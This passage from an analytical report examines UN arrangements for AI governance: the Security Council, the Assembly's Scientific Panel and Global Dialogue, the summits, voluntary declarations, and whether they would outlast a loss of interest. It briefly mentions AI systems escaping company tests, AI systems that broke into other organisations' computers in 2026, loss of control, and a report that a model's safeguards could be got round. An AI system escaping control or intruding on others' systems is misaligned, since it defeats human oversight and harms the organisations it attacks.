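The voting rules help show which of these is closer to the truth. Russia can block decisions in both the Security Council and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, so moving a subject from one to the other would not overcome a Russian objection. The General Assembly can act by majority, which is how it restarted the cyber talks after they failed in 2017. Overlap is therefore most useful when the second forum has different voting rules.

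Governments often disagree about whether using a second forum is insurance or forum shopping. When Canada took landmines out of the Geneva process in 1996, supporters of a ban saw the move as a way out of a deadlock, while opponents saw it as choosing a venue where the outcome was certain. The resulting treaty did not bind the countries that stayed away, so the second forum solved only part of the problem.

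Overlapping forums burden small countries most, because a government with one cyber specialist cannot send that person to two meetings at once. Extra forums can therefore give large countries more influence, even when every member has a seat. It helps to hold meetings one after another in the same city, as the Assembly does with its dialogue on AI, but governments still have to prepare for each one.

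International bodies reduce this waste when they divide the work. In 2001, a UN conference on small arms agreed on a voluntary programme under which governments promised to control their stockpiles, mark weapons so that investigators can trace them, and cooperate with Security Council arms embargoes. The Council then handled embargoes and disarmament in particular wars. Security Council Report suggests that cyber security could develop in the same way. The example is encouraging, but the Council took fourteen years after its first debate on small arms to adopt a resolution devoted to them.

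### Turning a subject into a security matter

Securitisation means presenting a subject as a security threat so that exceptional attention or powers seem justified. Critics fear that when the Security Council takes up a subject, discussion will narrow to threats, the five countries with vetoes will gain influence over everyone else, and development will receive less attention. Brazil raised this concern about AI in 2023, and India made a similar argument about climate change.

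Critics usually cite AIDS, as Sabrina Arias did. But it is hard to know how much the Council contributed to the rise in funding after 2000, or to the neglect of the epidemic's economic and human rights sides. Governments set up the Global Fund to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria in 2002, and the United States began its own large AIDS programme in 2003. Both paid for treatment, which goes beyond a narrow security response.

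Supporters reply that the Council can confine itself to a subject's effects on conflict. In 2024, 63 countries and the European Union said that its work on cyber security must "reinforce and complement" the Assembly's. Switzerland said more explicitly that developing rules was a task for the Assembly. The Council would then ask, for example, whether hackers were helping a government evade sanctions, or whether a cyberattack had cut off hospitals in a war. Its record on climate change suggests that it can keep to these limits, since it has asked missions to assess climate risks but has never tried to regulate emissions.

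However, the Council does not have to keep to them. Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, set legally binding rules for every country. In September 2025 Morocco suggested that the Council consider a similar approach to AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups, and Mozambique had earlier suggested that the Council help set norms on cyber security.

The veto makes resolutions like 1540 rare, but they give other countries the most reason to worry. The five permanent members could agree on duties for all countries that leave their own programmes alone, as resolution 1540 left their nuclear weapons. An AI resolution on the same model might require a poor country to police its hackers while placing no duties on the governments whose companies build the most powerful systems. The securitisation objection is therefore strongest when the permanent members agree.

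So far the Council's interest in AI does not seem to have pushed development concerns aside. Since the Council first met on AI in 2023, the General Assembly and the New Delhi summit have both given plenty of attention to poorer countries' access to the technology. This is only weak evidence, because the Council has done so little on AI.

### Can voluntary promises reduce pressure for real rules?

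The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, argues that voluntary declarations on AI can be worse than none. People who see repeated summits assume somebody is in charge. Campaigners spend their limited time drafting principles, and politicians answer demands for a law by saying that work is already under way. Floridi compares the effect to inflation, because each new declaration without enforcement carries less weight than the one before, just as money loses value when a government prints too much.

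Floridi does not object to all voluntary rules. Some lead towards binding ones, and he proposes four signs of this:

- The text has an end date or a way to review it.
- Governments present it as preparation for a binding agreement, with a timetable.
- It gives particular tasks to particular governments or companies.
- Someone has to monitor or report on progress.

He finds none of these in the Bletchley, Paris or New Delhi declarations, or in the ministers' statement from Seoul. His judgment of Seoul looks too harsh if one counts the separate promises companies made there to publish risk plans. Those promises give named companies a specific task, and outsiders can check whether each has published its plan.

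Floridi cites data protection as a case where voluntary rules did lead to law, since decades of non-binding guidelines shaped the European Union's data protection regulation. He thinks international AI rules may not be able to develop the same way, because Europe had a strong regulator, a clearly defined subject and an event that prompted action.

Small arms are a test case outside Europe. The 2001 programme was voluntary, but it included reporting and a review conference after five years, which ended without an agreed outcome in July 2006. That December the Assembly voted to start work on a binding treaty on arms sales, with only the United States against, and it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. The weak programme did not satisfy the demand for something stronger, and its visible failure may have increased that demand. But campaigners had wanted a treaty since the 1990s, so it might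 have come without the programme.

Cyber security fits Floridi's argument better. Governments agreed on eleven voluntary norms in 2015 and still have no treaty on what states may do to each other's computers. Russia has called for one, but Western governments have replied that existing international law and the norms are enough. Floridi warns about voluntary rules being used in this way. A UN convention on cybercrime, which 72 states signed when it opened for signature in October 2025, deals mainly with criminals and the sharing of evidence. But false reassurance may not be why there is no treaty on state hacking, since many governments want to keep their ability to hack others and would probably resist one even without the norms.

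Floridi does not measure whether declarations reduce public support for regulation. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, provides the closest evidence, though on a different subject. In six experiments, people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they were also offered a small, painless measure, which signed households up for green electricity unless they opted out. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the small measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. This suggests that false reassurance is a danger, and that governments could reduce it by saying plainly what a declaration does not do. But opinions about green electricity are only indirect evidence for the effect of a diplomatic text that most people have never heard of.

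### Do warnings wear out?

In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz found that people respond less to a warning after earlier false alarms. Floridi cites this work to support his argument. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) estimated in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that a tornado killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people in areas of the United States where the share of false tornado warnings was one standard deviation higher. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998), however, found in *Crying Wolf* that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people on the Carolina coast left home when a hurricane approached.

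These findings apply only loosely to forecasts of AI harm. A tornado warning names a place and a time, so people know within the hour whether it was right. Many AI forecasts give no date, so a year without harm does not prove them wrong. If an expert correctly says that a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, there is still about an 82 per cent chance that ten years will pass without one. Listeners who stop paying attention after those ten years are giving them too much weight. If the expert had said 20 per cent a year, there would be only about an 11 per cent chance of ten years without a disaster, and listeners would be right to trust the expert less.

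Forecasters can therefore protect their credibility by giving a probability and a time period, so that others can judge them fairly. If they always warn that disaster is just ahead, people are likely to trust them less, perhaps justifiably, as happens with false tornado alarms.

False alarms can also make people more reluctant to give warnings. In 2009 the WHO declared a swine flu pandemic that turned out milder than many had feared, and European politicians accused it of exaggerating. Some observers later suggested that this criticism was one reason the WHO waited more than four months to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the WHO was also short of money and worried about the affected countries' economies.

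Floridi instead thinks people stop listening because they see that nobody acts on the warnings about AI, which he accepts are true. If he is right, giving fewer warnings would not help.

The events of 2026 count against a strong form of either explanation. Years of warnings and non-binding declarations had not made governments ignore the danger, since France still took that summer's incidents to the Security Council. But it took a break-in to get their attention.

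## Would AI's present arrangements outlast a loss of interest?

More governments raised AI than climate change or human rights at the General Assembly's 2026 debate, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Interest at that level seldom lasts, so it matters which of AI's arrangements would continue without it.

One way to find out is to ask what would happen to each arrangement in 2027 if governments did everything they have already agreed to do and nothing else. No government would volunteer to host a summit, call a Security Council meeting, draft a resolution or give new money.

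### What would still happen in 2027

| Arrangement | Who can start it | Who can stop it | Who pays | Next fixed date | In 2027, without new effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | The Assembly, by majority | The Assembly, by majority | Existing UN staff; donors | Report for the 2027 Dialogue | Reports, if the money lasts |
| Global Dialogue | The Assembly, by majority | The Assembly, by majority | Existing UN staff; donors | New York, May 2027 | Meets |
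| AI summits | Any government willing to host | Nobody has to; they end without a host | The host | Geneva, 2027 | Meets; later summits need a host |
| Assembly resolutions on military AI | Any sponsor with a majority | A majority, or sponsors who give up | UN staff and meeting services | Only what the latest resolution sets | No new resolution |
| Autonomous weapons talks | The 128 parties, by consensus | Any one party, when the mandate ends | The parties | Expert sessions in 2027 | Meet |
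| Council meetings on AI | The month's president, with nine votes if a member objects | Seven members, by withholding their votes | The UN budget | None | No meeting |
| Council expert group on technology | Any interested members | Its own members, by losing interest | No budget of its own | Its chairs decide | Lapses |

The Panel and the Dialogue are well placed to outlast a loss of interest because their meetings, reports and briefings need no further decision. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created both, the Dialogue meets every year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, and the Panel presents its yearly report at that meeting. The Panel's co-chairs can also brief the whole Assembly up to twice a year.

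The summits depend on volunteers. Switzerland has agreed to host in 2027, and early signs are that the meeting will return to safety and security, according to Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*. (Tony Oweke, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries.)

The Security Council is the only one of these bodies that can impose duties on every country, but it has no set date for discussing AI. If its presidency follows the usual alphabetical order, Britain should hold it in April 2027 and France in December. Both are willing to raise AI, but neither is required to.

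### The review of 2027 and 2028

The Assembly left open whether the Panel and the Dialogue will continue in the long term. Under its resolution, it "may" decide this when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, during the session that runs from September 2027 to September 2028. Oweke thinks governments could renew both, add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue, start talks on a treaty, or shut down the UN's work on AI.

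If governments decide nothing, the Dialogue would go on meeting. Neither it nor the Panel has an end date, and under the rule the Assembly adopted in March 2026, such mandates continue until governments decide otherwise. But the Panel members' three-year terms run out in early 2029, and the Panel would then have no members unless the Secretary-General recommended a new list and the Assembly approved it.

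This arrangement should survive a loss of interest fairly well. Abstentions do not count in Assembly votes, so a modest number of interested governments could reappoint the Panel if the rest did not care enough to vote against it. In the Security Council, the same indifference would prevent a meeting, because holding one needs nine votes in favour. The United States could not stop the reappointment alone either, since it lost the vote in 2026 by 117 to two.

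Governments also have little power to hold up the Panel's reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the Panel with the IPCC and its counterpart on biodiversity. In both of those bodies, a plenary of all member governments sets the rules, and governments review drafts and approve the summaries. An assessment takes the IPCC six to seven years and the biodiversity body about three. The AI Panel has no plenary and reports every year, but governments may find it easier to ignore a report they had no part in.

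The Panel could also lose influence while still publishing if people stop trusting it. Four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report* lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, and criticises the lack of published amounts or conditions. It does not treat this as evidence that donors control the Panel. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assessed. The Assembly's resolution calls for voluntary contributions to be public, so the failure to publish the amounts is hard to excuse.

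### What Council members could do without a vote

In March 2026, Security Council Report proposed that the Council adopt for technology several mechanisms it already uses for other themes. Their main advantage is that members can set up most of them without a resolution, so the United States and Russia can refuse to take part but cannot veto them.

The expert group has moved fastest, going from proposal to first meeting in under eight months. Security Council Report suggested that the group meet before mandate renewals, after serious incidents, and occasionally on subjects the Council has barely discussed, such as quantum computing. The UN's disarmament office would help prepare the meetings, and the chairs could circulate a summary without attributing views to anyone.

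Judging by the Security Council's groups on women and on civilians, the AI group should last if a permanent member keeps convening it and UN staff write its papers. But those two groups have worked largely by advising diplomats just before they renew a mission's mandate. This suits some dangers from technology, such as disinformation against peacekeepers, which the Council addressed in its resolutions on South Sudan in 2024 and 2025. An AI system that escaped from a company's tests would fall outside this process, because no mission's mandate covers such tests.

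The group's coverage of all technology is also a risk. Security Council Report reasons that a narrower group would soon be out of date and miss how technologies combine. But such a broad subject may not attract specialists, judging by the Assembly's 1988 item on science. Meetings on a named country or incident would reduce the problem.

Security Council Report also proposed voluntary commitments. The signatories would arrange a yearly open debate among themselves, ask UN officials about technology when they brief on particular countries, hold meetings on major cyber incidents, and write a handover note at the end of each presidency.

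Four signatories would be enough to guarantee a yearly debate. Twelve of the Security Council's fifteen members hold the presidency in any calendar year, so at least one of the four would preside. If only one permanent member signed, it would preside in about four years out of five.

Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece made a looser promise on 31 December 2025. According to the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, the four Council members issued a statement committing them to "remain seized" of what AI means for the Council's work. Slovenia's term ended that night, and Denmark and Greece leave at the end of 2026, after which France will be the only one of the four on the Council.

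Russia has told the Council that it does not support regular meetings on information security. It might object to each yearly debate, but the organisers would need only nine votes to hold it. The commitments are more likely to fail because signatories leave or do only what is easiest than because Russia objects. Outsiders could at least easily check whether the debate takes place each year.

Outside the Council, Security Council Report wants governments to revive the Group of Friends on E-Governance and Cyber Security. That group dates from 2017, when only a few states took part in the UN's cyber talks, and it lost much of its purpose once the talks opened to all states. It could now brief other governments on the Council's work and help departing Council members pass on their priorities. Governments could also form a separate group on AI and security, since the two existing groups of friends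 on AI deal with development and capacity-building. This seems a promising idea that would take little effort, given that the group of friends on climate grew from 27 states to more than 80. The AI group would need a founder as persistent as Germany was on climate or Switzerland was on protecting civilians.

UN officials could also compile an aide-mémoire on technology, like the one on protecting civilians. Security Council Report has made a preliminary version, but many of its entries concern terrorists' use of the internet, and it includes little that diplomats could copy into a text about AI. An aide-mémoire would become useful for AI only after members had secured a few sentences on the subject in particular mandates.

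Security Council Report has suggested that the General Assembly ask the Secretary-General how the Assembly and the Security Council should divide work on cyber security. The precedent is discouraging, because governments did not create the small committee that the Secretary-General recommended in 2005 to connect the two bodies' work on small arms.

### Briefings and bodies that already exist

In *Aware but Unwired*, the Center on International Cooperation identifies five gaps in the Security Council's work on AI. Members have no regular access to technical experts. They consider AI in some country discussions but not others. They have trouble establishing who is responsible for harm. They have not worked out when a danger involving AI amounts to a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the finding required before sanctions or force. They also use AI less than the rest of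 the UN does.

The Center proposes recurring briefings, attention to AI in country analysis, more use of existing expert bodies, and clearer thinking about Article 39. It rules out a new agenda item or subsidiary body because the permanent members would not agree on one.

This is a good reason not to seek a subsidiary body, since the Council's formal committees work by consensus. It is a weaker reason not to seek an agenda item, because adopting one is a procedural decision that permanent members cannot veto. A better objection is that an agenda item would do little by itself, as the quiet years on small arms showed. But if the Council then went three years without discussing AI, its January summary would at least show that.

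Whether the Security Council keeps receiving briefings depends on how its members arrange them. In 2024 one member had a request for a yearly briefing removed from the presidential statement on science, and a permanent member could veto the same request in a resolution. Council presidents could instead take turns inviting the Secretary-General's staff to brief, which requires no agreed text, but this would in effect be a voluntary commitment.

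Existing expert bodies can also lose their mandates. The experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, and reported on its hackers' thefts, lost theirs after Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024. A general text clarifying Article 39 of the UN Charter would face the same veto. The Security Council is more likely to find that a particular event threatens international peace, as it did with Ebola in 2014.

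The Center is probably right that AI tools for mediators and peacekeepers are the easiest place to start. But agreement at the AI summits also became easier as hosts shifted the focus from dangers to benefits. The Council could likewise discuss AI every year and seldom mention the risks.

### A resolution modelled on 1540

Morocco's suggestion is the most ambitious because it would create binding duties on governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, as resolution 1540 does for weapons of mass destruction. If these duties also had no end date, they would do better on the next-year test than any current AI arrangement.

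Any permanent member could veto it, but it has better prospects than most binding texts. The United States led the original resolution, and at the 2025 debate China urged the Council to focus first on the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs. The permanent members could adopt it without limiting their own programmes, which is the main reason other countries might object. The biggest obstacle is the Trump administration's opposition to global rules on AI.

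AI would be harder to control than uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count its containers, but anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it. Governments would also have to agree on which models were dangerous, and that could change within months. An agreement based on a capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, would go out of date more slowly than one based on a model's size.

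Members could take a smaller step without a new resolution. Resolution 1540 already covers biological weapons. When the Council renewed the resolution's committee in November 2022, it noted that non-state groups might exploit rapid advances in science and technology. Governments could use the open consultations in the committee's 2027 review to examine how AI changes the risk, even if one member kept the subject out of the committee's conclusions.

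Neither step would deal with loss of control. The systems that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 belonged to AI developers, not terrorists.

### A roadmap for the Dialogue

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, want the Dialogue to produce a roadmap with six annexes over its first two meetings. The annexes would cover:

1. a common way to test the most advanced models;
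2. a declaration on AI and reliable information;
3. access to computing power, data and skills;
4. guidelines for governments' own use of AI;
5. ways to make national rules compatible;
6. options for organising international work on AI.

The Assembly did not design the Dialogue for negotiation, and governments do not negotiate its summaries. The closest it comes is that the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities and pass the result to the review. The timetable is also short. The two meetings are ten months apart, whereas governments negotiated the Pandemic Agreement for more than three years and still have not finished its single annex.

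The co-chairs would do better to choose one or two of the six. The paper on options for organising the work would probably be the easiest and would be ready when the review needed it. The testing framework would do the most for safety, but it needs the companies that build the models to cooperate. The United States could not veto the framework in the Assembly, but it could discourage American companies from taking part.

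### If investors and the press lose interest

These arrangements had a brief, early test in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reports that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

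Diplomats continued to work on AI. In November the Council's expert group met for the first time, the Council held a formal meeting on AI, and governments in Geneva gave the autonomous weapons talks a new mandate. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reports that the Geneva conference also approved estimated costs for 2027. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states supported an Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that autumn, close to the 166 that supported one in December 2024.

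In late November an Assembly committee also approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected. RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, describes the draft as support for the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. Kommersant reports that it excludes military AI and was co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

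This vote is more worrying for the Panel than the fall in shares. The Assembly had created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote fifteen months earlier. The European Union opposed the new text, and two of its members, Germany and Spain, help pay for the Panel. They may have disliked the sponsor or the wording rather than the Panel. But if governments come to see the Panel as Russia's cause, its donors may give less before the review.

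The fall in share prices was a weak test of whether the arrangements would outlast a loss of interest. It lasted only weeks, and several of the meetings had been scheduled before it began. Newspapers may not have lost interest in AI at all. The episode shows at most that a sharp fall in share prices does not immediately put an end to diplomatic meetings on AI.

A slump lasting until the review of 2027 and 2028 would do more harm. Presidents and prime ministers would gain less from attending a summit or a Council debate, so summits and debates would probably suffer first. The Dialogue would still meet, perhaps with junior officials. A long slump might also slow the development of AI, but attention could fall much faster than the danger.

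### If there is a serious incident

An incident would quickly put AI in front of the Council. Any member can raise a subject under "any other business" in closed consultations, generally without the others' agreement. UN officials can ask for the same slot, as they did in October 2023 to describe the difficulty of withdrawing peacekeepers from Mali. A formal meeting would need nine votes at most. After the incidents of summer 2026, the Council took about ten weeks to hold one, but it could meet within days if lives were at stake.

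Agreeing on a text would be harder. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so the government with the most to explain would often have a veto. The Council might then respond as it did to Covid-19, when it stalled for months while the United States and China argued, chiefly over whether to mention the WHO, until members agreed to leave it out. After an AI incident, members might argue over whether to name the company or country where the failure began, and leaving that out would remove much of what other governments needed to know.

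The government closest to the incident might also act alone. Rudaw, a Kurdish news network, reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from some of its models. The department was responding to a report that people could get round the safeguards on one model, Fable 5, and use it to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic disputed this but disabled the models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company had added safeguards, so one government and one company settled a matter that affected users in many countries.

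Kingdon's account of policy windows implies that supporters of international rules would benefit from an incident only if they had a proposal ready. Several ideas already have support, including better reporting of incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Security Council Report suggests that campaigners, companies and researchers form a working group that could help members draft a text. The group would have to do most of this work while few people were paying attention.

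### If the UN cuts its budget

A budget cut would threaten the arrangements that do best on the next-year test. The Panel and the Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget. Staff from several UN bodies support them within existing resources, and donors are supposed to help with the rest. If those bodies lose staff, AI work will compete with their older duties. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that UN bodies working on AI already fight over mandates as donations shrink.

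The Panel's dependence on donors is a second weakness. Voluntary funding can fall far short. The Climate Security Mechanism, for example, had raised less than half of the money it sought by the end of 2025. Nobody outside the UN can tell whether the Panel has a similar shortfall without knowing how much each donor gives.

The Assembly exempted mandates that create institutions from its review of old mandates. This should protect the Panel's mandate, but the Panel could still run out of staff. New money from the regular budget would need a two-thirds majority, and governments normally try to settle the budget by consensus. The United States, which pays the largest share, therefore has more influence over the Panel's funding than over its existence.

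On 30 June 2026 the Assembly changed the UN's financial rules. According to a UN transcript, Secretary-General António Guterres said the next day that the budget process had long contained a "fundamental contradiction", because governments do not always pay in full and on time. The new rules may ease the shortage but cannot make governments pay.

Host governments pay for the AI summits, so UN cuts would hardly affect them. The Council's expert group needs little more than a room, someone to chair it and a few hours of officials' time. Such cheap arrangements depend most on enthusiasm. People who want AI to stay on the agenda therefore have reason to keep them alongside arrangements with fixed dates, which depend most on money.

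### Speed, and who holds the evidence

AI changes faster than the dangers that international bodies have handled best. The ozone panels could take up to four years over an assessment because the chemistry stayed the same. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the AI Panel's statement that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

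A yearly report with extra briefs is a sensible response, but no government has to decide anything when the Panel publishes. The parties to the ozone treaty could tighten a limit at their next yearly meeting, and the 1992 change became binding ten months after it was agreed. For AI, the next scheduled decisions are the Assembly's review and the end of the weapons talks' mandate in 2028. Companies may release several generations of models before then.

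Private companies also hold much more of the evidence about AI than they did about ozone loss. British scientists measured the loss of ozone over Antarctica without needing anything from DuPont, and other scientists later detected illegal CFC production from air samples. Outsiders cannot measure how an AI model behaves inside a company, because the company holds the model, the test results and the records of what its systems did. The Panel's task is to analyse existing research, and it has no right to inspect a model or demand records.

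Outsiders learn some things without the developers' help. Hugging Face knew about the 2026 break-ins because it was a victim. Public institutes, such as Britain's, also test some models, though only with the companies' cooperation. But if a dangerous failure harms nobody outside the company, only the company may know about it, and such failures give early warning of a slow-building risk. If companies published less when interest fell, the Panel could meet every deadline and still have little new to tell governments.
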